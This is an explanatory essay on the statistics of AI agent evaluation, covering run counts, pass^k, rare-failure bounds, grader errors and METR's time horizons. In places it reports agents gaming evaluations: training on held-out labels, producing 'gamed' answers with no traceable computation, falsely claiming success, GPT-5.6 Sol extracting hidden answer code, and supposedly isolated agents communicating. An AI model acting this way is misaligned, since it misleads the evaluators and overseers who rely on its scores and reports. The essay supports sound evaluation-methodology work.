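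Five runs are also too few to estimate the success rate on any single case precisely. If an agent passes three times out of five, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 23% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side takes roughly 100 runs. Even five passes out of five are compatible with a true rate of 57%. Some of the 15 cases that always passed probably fail sometimes, because an agent with an 80% success rate passes five times in a row about a third of the time. With more runs, cases can move from the stable group to the mixed one, but not back.

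Scores can vary widely between attempts even when agents earn partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents operate business software through a web browser, usually for more than 100 steps, and earn credit for each checkpoint they complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three attempts at the same personnel task, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on an expense claim, although the researchers had restored the software to the same state before each attempt. They picked these tasks as illustrations, but across the whole benchmark, the best of three scores for four models still averaged about eight points more than a single score.

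Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to early decisions that use up the agent's limited number of steps. This is plausible, but they did not test it by resuming runs from those decisions. They also suggest that Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, which scored 0.10 on the expense claim three times, fails in the same way every time. Three low scores are weak evidence for this, because an agent that does well in one attempt out of three will do badly three times in a row about 30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 twice on the same task and then 0.70.

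### The order of close rivals

To rank two agents, an evaluator only needs to know which one scores higher, but when the scores are close, finding out can take more runs than estimating either score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how many runs this takes on a single task. The agent receives a program that uses details such as the airline, route and departure time to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. It may run up to 40 experiments to improve the program. The researchers then test the result on a million flights that the agent has never seen.

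The score is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148. The researchers collected 584 runs across three studies. In the most detailed study, they combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six agents 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine.

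The six agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a gap of 0.0095. A typical agent's own scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so two runs of the same agent usually differed by more than that gap. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained some of the finished programs, the scores changed by only about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation between runs comes from what the agents did rather than from measurement error.

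They then compared pairs of agents that used the same model, taking every possible set of three runs from each. The agent with the lower average over all its runs came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair. The table below extends the calculation to more runs, assuming that the measured gaps are the true ones and that averages follow a bell curve.

| Scaffolds compared, both with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Gap in average score | Wrong order, 3 runs each | Wrong order, 10 runs each | Wrong order, 52 runs each |
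|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi and OpenCode | 0.0053 | 28% | 14% | 1% |
| pi and Hermes | 0.0015 | 44% | 39% | 26% |

Detecting the largest gap between scaffolds would take about 39 runs of each scaffold with the larger model GLM-5.3, about 66 with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and about 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash, using the error rates from the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues. Smaller gaps take many more runs, so a complete ranking of the six agents is impractical. Two of them had averages only 0.0003 apart, and if that is the true difference, detecting it would take well over 10,000 runs of each.

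The same experiment showed larger differences clearly. Every run that followed the rules improved on the original program, so a single run would usually have been enough to show that the agents help. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, about seven times the standard error of that gain. Detecting a gain of that size takes about 21 runs of each model. With only one run of each, GLM-5.3 Flash would have scored higher 28% of the time.

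All these figures are for one task, and even a small change to it affects them. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, the average improvement over the original program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092. The gap between the best and worst of the six agents fell to 0.0021 and the standard deviation between runs to 0.0060. By the same formula, telling the best agent from the worst would take about 130 runs of each, compared with 20 on the original test.

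### The best of many runs

The highest score in a large set of runs depends entirely on the most unusual runs. Ten of the 312 runs in the detailed study broke the task's rules, and the seven highest scores all came from these ten. In five of them, the agent trained its program on labelled flights meant only for evaluation. In the other five, it wrote a program whose prediction for one flight depended on which other flights were in the same batch.

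Leaving out the ten odd runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changes the gap between the highest and lowest averages, which goes from 0.0098 to 0.0095. The best score is more sensitive because it comes from a single run, while each run has only a small weight in an average.

The meaning of "best" also changes with the number of runs. At the overall rule-breaking rate of 3.2%, a set of three runs has about a 9% chance of including at least one that broke the rules, and a set of 52 has about an 82% chance. So the best of three is usually a good attempt that followed the rules, while the best of 52 is more likely to come from a run that broke them.

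For this reason, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discard any run that breaks the rules before they choose the best. They calculated what a developer would get by making three attempts, choosing the valid program with the highest evaluation score, and testing it on the hidden flights. The median score rose from 0.7412 with one attempt to 0.7493 with three, a gain of 0.0081 with a 95% interval of 0.0063 to 0.0098. With ten attempts it was 0.7548. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

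Three runs are enough to choose a good program but not to rank two agents. The developer is comparing finished programs, and each one scores almost the same whenever anyone tests it. A ranking of agents depends on how well their future runs will go, and three past runs are weak evidence of that.

The typical result of this policy is also much easier to estimate than the record, which depends on a single run. Three runs all fall below the 79th percentile of single runs about half the time, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.5, so the median best of three is close to that percentile. About 60 of the 312 runs lie above it.

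The policy needs an accurate score to choose by. Here, the evaluation score ranked the runs in nearly the same order as the hidden test (rank correlation 0.99). With a noisier score, the developer would often pick the luckiest program instead of the best. The researchers also designed the policy after they had seen the results. On the following year's flights, the policy gained only 0.0022.

### Success every time

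Estimating pass^k is hard because raising a success rate to a high power magnifies any error in it. If an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time, it succeeds eight times in a row 43% of the time. An evaluator who measures 85% instead would calculate 27%, and one who measures 95% would calculate 66%. For small errors,

error in p^k ≈ k · p^(k−1) · error in p

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, each point of error in the success rate becomes 3.8 points of error in pass^8.

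Shi and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why agents that complete many checkpoints rarely finish a whole task. If a task has 12 checkpoints and the agent passes each with 95% probability, it passes all of them only 54% of the time. At 93% per checkpoint, this falls to 42%. The calculation assumes that checkpoints are independent, but in one of their tasks a wrongly created customer record made four later checks fail. When failures cluster like this, an agent completes the whole task more often than the formula predicts.

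The counting formula for pass^k is correct on average, but its estimate for a single task can be far off. With ten runs and k = 8, it gives 100% if all ten succeed, 20% if nine do, 2% if eight do, and zero otherwise. An agent with a 90% success rate gets 100% about 35% of the time, 20% about 39% of the time, and 2% or less in the remaining cases. These estimates average to the correct value of 43%, but each one is off by more than 20 percentage points.

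Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives less extreme values, but they are too high on average. With ten runs of a task whose true success rate is 50%, the result averages 2.4%, six times the true value of 0.4%.

Averaging over tasks makes pass^k usable. Suppose an agent has a 90% success rate on every task and attempts each one ten times:

| Number of tasks | Standard error of pass@1 | Standard error of pass^8 |
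|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 points | 42 points |
| 32 | 1.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |

These errors apply to the particular tasks in the benchmark. Adding tasks does not reduce an error that affects all of them. If a slow server lowers every task's success rate from 90% to 88%, pass@1 falls by two points and pass^8 by seven, however many tasks there are.

### Failures that have not happened yet

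Suppose an agent never deletes a customer's files in 300 test runs. To find out how often it might still do so, let q be the probability of a deletion in one run. The chance of n independent runs without a deletion is (1 − q)^n. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so

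q ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes no deletions in 300 runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its deletion rate at about 1%. A company that ran this agent 10,000 times a day could still face 100 deletions a day.

Two of the six agents in the airline study broke no rules in 52 runs. By the rule of three, their true violation rate could be almost 6%, which is higher than the 3.2% for all six agents together. An agent with a 3.2% rate would have a clean record after 52 runs about 18% of the time. The two clean records are therefore little evidence that these agents are more careful than the others.

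In *New Paper*, a summary of research on agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. Demonstrating 99.9% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000. If one run fails, demonstrating 99.9% takes about 4,700 runs in total.

The runs must also cover enough different situations. Suppose an agent deletes files on 1% of tasks, and does so every time it attempts one of those tasks. If the evaluator runs ten tasks 30 times each, there is a 90% chance that none of them triggers the deletion. Running 300 different tasks once each lowers that chance to 5%.

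Rare failures are also easy to miss in an average. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent on average.

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as a property separate from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's 165 questions and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. (They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.) Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed,

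outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task contributes 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore have very different scores.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. Newer models were much more accurate but not reliably more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Like Raj and colleagues, they found that agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order. The summary of an earlier draft reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% across 14 models. In the final paper, Rabanser and colleagues thank readers who found a mistake in the calculation in an earlier preprint, so these figures may be out of date.

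Outcome consistency is only partly independent of accuracy. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), or 1 minus four times the within-task variance. Accuracy limits that variance, so an agent with 95% accuracy can't have a consistency below 0.81. An agent that fails nearly every task also scores high. On GAIA's hardest questions, the variances that Mustahsan and colleagues measured give a consistency of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for the far more accurate GPT-5.

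This may partly explain why small models do well on the measure. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Comparing models only on tasks that they solve about equally often could separate the two explanations.

Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Five runs can't split evenly, so a task with a true success rate of 50% contributes 0.2 on average to the consistency score instead of 0. The corrected score is 1 − (1 − measured score) / 0.8, so a measured consistency of 0.6 corresponds to a true value of about 0.5.

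Apart from this bias, consistency settles about as easily as other averages over tasks, given enough tasks. If half of the tasks give the same result in all five runs, a quarter split four to one, and a quarter split three to two, the standard error is about 0.03 with 165 tasks and 0.08 with 26. Small differences between models on the 26 airline tasks could easily be due to chance.

### What each statistic needs

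The run counts in this table come from the examples above and would differ for agents that vary more or less from run to run.

| Statistic | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many tasks | Many tasks, with one or a few runs of each | There are too few tasks, or one disturbance affects a whole sweep |
| Success rate on one task | About 100 runs for a margin of ten points | Five runs leave a range as wide as 23% to 88% |
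| Order of two close agents | 39 to 113 runs of each for the largest gaps between scaffolds in the airline study | Three runs of each give the wrong order 28% to 44% of the time |
| Highest score in a large set | A check of the top runs for rule-breaking | A few unusual runs determine it, and it changes with the number of runs |
| Best valid result of three | A check for rule-breaking and an accurate score to choose by | A noisy score favours the luckiest run |
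| pass^k | At least k runs per task, and many tasks | The power magnifies small errors in the success rate |
| Rate of a rare failure | About 3/q runs without a failure to rule out a rate of q, on varied tasks | A short clean record looks like proof of safety |
| Outcome consistency | At least two runs per task, many tasks, and a correction for the number of runs | An agent that always fails gets a perfect score |

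## Errors that more runs do not remove

A thousand runs can pin down an agent's success rate to within a few points and still give the wrong number, because repetition reduces only the errors that vary from run to run. Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Variance measures how much estimates would differ if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times. Bias is the gap between the average of those estimates and the true value, and more runs do not change it.

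Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, but a faulty grader passes 55% of its runs. The bias is five points.

| Runs | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 45% to 65% | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 52% to 58% | 5.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 54% to 56% | 5.0 points |

With 100 runs, the confidence interval usually contains the true rate of 50%. With 1,000 runs, the interval is narrower and usually excludes the true rate, so the evaluator becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

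### Graders that accept or reject wrongly

If a grader passes a share a of correct solutions and a share b of wrong ones, an agent with a true success rate of p gets

measured success rate = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If a grader accepts 95% of correct solutions (a = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (b = 0.10), an agent that solves 20% of tasks scores 27% on average, and one that solves 90% scores 86.5%. The gap between them shrinks by 15%, from 70 percentage points to 59.5. An agent that solves two thirds of the tasks gets the right score on average, because the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions cancel out.

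Real graders' errors are not spread evenly. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentioned, it will reject the same correct solution every time, and running more replicates will not remove the error.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) looked for grading errors in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark whose scripts grade long professional tasks against experts' answers. For each of five models, they took one run of each of 108 tasks and ran the benchmark's own graders again on the saved output, which was possible for 97 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 23 recorded passes, but nine failed when re-graded, while two recorded failures passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15 recorded passes, lost two of them and gained two others. Re-grading cut GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 from eight tasks to one.

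Running the graders five times on the same output always gave the same verdict, so the differences between the original grades and the re-grades aren't random. But the re-grade isn't necessarily correct. For example, the saved output might lack a file that was present during the original grading.

Re-running a grader also can't reveal a bad rule, because the grader will apply the same rule again. Sediqin and colleagues' method can overturn failures caused by one kind of bad rule, a formatting requirement that the task never stated. For example, it can overturn a failure if the agent wrote "result.csv" where the grader expected "results.csv", provided the values in the file are right. They overturned no failures this way, because every candidate run had wrong values. To find other bad rules, someone has to read the grader's code or examine the solutions it rejects.

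### Credit for shortcuts

An agent can also get a correct answer without doing the work that the task is meant to test. In the airline-delay study, runs that broke the rules produced the seven highest scores. Sediqin and colleagues looked for a subtler problem, correct values with no apparent source. They checked whether each value in an answer came from the output of a command, a file the agent had read, or the prompt. If a correct value had no source and the task required a computation, a language model voted three times on whether the agent had made it up. Two yes votes were enough to label the run "gamed". A run could also get this label if the agent copied a value from the prompt that it should have computed.

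The share of runs labeled as gamed ranged from 10 of 97 for Claude Opus 5 to 49 of 97 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers checked all 49 by hand and upheld the label in each case. The label means that they found no traceable computation where the task required one. It doesn't establish that the agent intended to cheat, because the model might have worked out the value in its reasoning or remembered it from training.

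The check also misses some shortcuts. To test it, Sediqin and colleagues planted correct answers in runs that had already passed. The check caught 36 of 38 planted answers that had no source, but only 2 of 45 that a script had written. It will therefore usually miss an agent that uses a program to print an invented number.

Repeating a task can expose a lucky guess, since the next guess will probably be wrong, but it doesn't expose an answer that the model has memorized or copies from the prompt every time.

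### Choosing a run after seeing its score

A developer who runs a benchmark several times and publishes the best result will usually overstate the agent's score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five is on average 1.7 points above the agent's true score, and the best of ten is 2.3 points above it. Other people who repeat the evaluation will usually get a lower score, even though the agent and the benchmark have not changed. Publishing the average of all the scores removes this bias.

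A score can also be too high when a developer tries ten prompts on a benchmark and reports only the best one's score. Averaging more runs of the benchmark with that prompt reduces random error, but part of the prompt's advantage may be specific to those tasks. It is safer to choose the set-up on a small group of tasks and test it on a larger, separate group. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes this procedure.

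Looking only at the tasks an agent passed can also introduce selection bias. Sediqin and colleagues ran 50 tasks five more times with each model and called a task unstable if its repeats did not all fall into the same band (pass, partial credit or fail). On unstable tasks that the original run passed, the repeats scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower than that run, on a scale from 0 to 1. On unstable tasks that the original run failed, they scored 0.27 to 0.67 higher.

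If a task's results vary and the recorded run passed, at least some of the repeats must have scored lower, so lower scores on repeats aren't evidence that anyone picked flattering runs. Across all tasks, the rises and falls in score nearly cancelled. The average of a single unselected sweep is therefore unbiased, but its list of passed tasks overstates what the agent can do reliably.

### Drift, crashes and shared luck

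If a provider updates a hosted model halfway through an evaluation, the average score may describe neither version. The evaluator can look for an update by comparing early and late runs of the same tasks. With 500 runs in each half, the difference has a standard error of about three points, so a ten-point drop would stand out but a three-point drop usually would not. The comparison also cannot detect an update made before the first run. If an evaluator tests one agent in March and another in April, they cannot distinguish the effect of an update between the two tests from a difference between the agents.

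When some runs crash, the success rate depends on how the evaluator counts them. If 20 out of 100 runs crash and 54 of the other 80 pass, the success rate is 54% if crashes count as failures and 67.5% if the evaluator leaves them out. If no runs had crashed, the rate could have been anywhere from 54% to 74%, depending on how many of those 20 would have passed.

Excluding crashed runs is correct if the crashes are unrelated to how well the agent was doing. But a long run has more time to crash, and the agent may be more likely to be struggling in long runs. Sometimes the agent itself causes the crash, for example by filling the disk. Restarting crashed runs, as METR does when its infrastructure breaks, has the same problem, because the new run replaces one that might have been going badly.

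Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs in which the account ran out of credit, the sandbox failed or the agent made no tool calls. The last rule could remove real failures, since an agent may answer without using its tools. Only 87 of the 108 tasks had five completed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the other 21 were unusually long or difficult, the results for the 87 don't represent the whole benchmark.

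The same chance conditions can also affect every run, which increases the variance of the runs' average just as grouping related tasks does. Within a single evaluation, this shared effect acts like a bias. Suppose all the runs use the same overloaded server, which gives any two of them a correlation of only 0.02. The average of 1,000 runs is then about as precise as the average of 48 independent runs, and at a success rate of 50%, no number of runs can bring the standard error below seven percentage points.

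Runs that share files or a network can change each other's results, for example if one agent leaves a solution where another finds it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an evaluation in which supposedly isolated agents communicated with each other, so their runs were not independent.

### How many recorded passes hold up

Sediqin and colleagues combine four checks and call a recorded pass "trusted" only if it clears all of them:

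- The benchmark's grader passes the saved output again.
- The values in the answer have a traceable source.
- The agent did not falsely report success despite a concrete defect in its work.
- Five repeats all fall into the same score band.

On the 50 repeated tasks, the five models had 84 recorded passes between them. Only 19 of these, or 22.6%, cleared all four checks.

At least 46 of the 84 passes failed because a check found an actual problem. Another 19 failed for lack of evidence: ten could not be re-graded offline, one re-grade was inconclusive, and eight had no answer values to trace. Leaving out the ten that could not be re-graded raises the share that cleared every check only to 25.7%, or 19 of 74. Even if all 19 passes with missing evidence had cleared every check, the total would be 38 of 84, or 45%.

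The benchmark's scores are not necessarily four times too high, because 20 of the 84 passes failed the stability check, and a task's instability does not make an average wrong. The re-grading and shortcut checks are more relevant to bias, because the errors they find may recur in every run.

The stability check can also miss errors because it compares the repeats with each other and not with the recorded run. One of the 19 trusted passes, by Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a recorded score of 1 but scored 0 in all five repeats. It counted as stable because the repeats agreed.

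Results were better on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where 76 of 180 recorded passes cleared all four checks. Instability was the most common reason for failure, affecting 68 passes.

Sediqin and colleagues calculated a signal share of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between tasks (0.143) rather than within them (0.040). Anything that recurs across runs of a task counts as signal. If a grader wrongly rewards the same shortcut on the same task every time, the error adds to the variance between tasks and can raise the signal share.

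In one set of repeated runs with this model, 25.3% of 87 tasks were unstable. In another, which used 50 of the same tasks and the same settings, 46.0% were. Sediqin and colleagues conclude that a verdict based on five runs is only a sample. That is true, but a simple test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

Another possible explanation is that both sets contain essentially the same group of unstable tasks, reported once with 65 stable tasks and once with 27. The detailed results show almost the same number of unstable tasks in both sets, 22 and 23. In each set, five of these had a recorded pass, nine had partial credit, and the rest had a recorded failure. Within each of these groups, the average change in score also matched to within 0.01. Independent runs would rarely agree so closely. If this explanation is right, the higher percentage reflects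 which tasks the researchers selected. That selection would also help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks so much less stable than the other four models on the same 50 tasks. The researchers describe the 50 as a random draw, and only the results for each task could settle whether the two sets share the same unstable tasks.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR measures agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent would succeed half the time. The length is the time that a skilled person would need. To find it, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

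success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) reports that the evaluation's result depends on how METR scores cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold.

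| How cheating runs count | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The choice matters so much because the test has few very long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and none is longer than 30 hours. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours therefore depends on extending the curve far beyond the data, and changing the scores of a few long tasks can change the estimate greatly.

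More runs would hardly narrow even METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR computes its intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). More runs reduce only the variation from the last step, and METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty.

A rough estimate based on GPT-5, an older model, suggests that more runs would help only slightly. On tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it had a 50% chance of success on every mixed task, the variance within tasks would be 1/3 × 0.25, or about 0.083, out of a total of 0.25. Going from six runs per task to unlimited runs would then narrow the interval by only about 4%. If GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly,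 its interval of 5 to 40 hours would narrow to roughly 5.2 to 38 hours.

More runs would not reduce the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, because the gap comes from a decision about what counts as success. If METR leaves out cheating runs, several long tasks have no data, so more runs could help a little. But if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs come mostly from attempts that were going well, and the estimate would be too high.

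The shape of the curve can also cause bias. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This strictly improved the results, but the estimated horizon fell to nine hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope gently, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

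Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted more flexible curves to results from 26 AI systems. Tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, so raising the horizon from three to 30 minutes represents much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show how well the curve fits.

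Adding tasks reduces uncertainty that repeating runs does not. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which made the intervals for recent models much narrower. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the new tasks are more open-ended, which makes them harder to grade.

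### What others need to check a score

Readers can look for most of these errors themselves if the evaluator publishes enough detail:

- The exact versions of the model, scaffold, inference engine, container and grader, along with the prompts, temperature, reasoning setting and limits on time and tokens. Without these, someone who repeats the evaluation may be testing a different agent.
- The date and time of every run, so that readers can compare early and late runs.
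- The number of sweeps and set-ups the evaluator tried, including unpublished ones, and how they chose which to report.
- Every run that the evaluator excluded, restarted or re-scored, with the reason and the original score. Readers can then recalculate the result under a different rule, as METR did for cheating.
- The result of each run on each task, not just averages. Readers need these to calculate the variance within tasks, make paired comparisons with other agents, or find out whether two sets of repeats contain the same unstable tasks.
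- Full logs and final outputs, along with the grader's code. Sediqin and colleagues could not have done their first three checks without them.

If evaluators publish all their tasks, developers may train future models on them, deliberately or not. METR publishes its raw results and analysis code but keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Outsiders can therefore fit a different curve to the results, but for most tasks they can't check whether the grader was right.

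Readers also need to know who could have blocked a result's publication. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and says their review did not change its conclusions.
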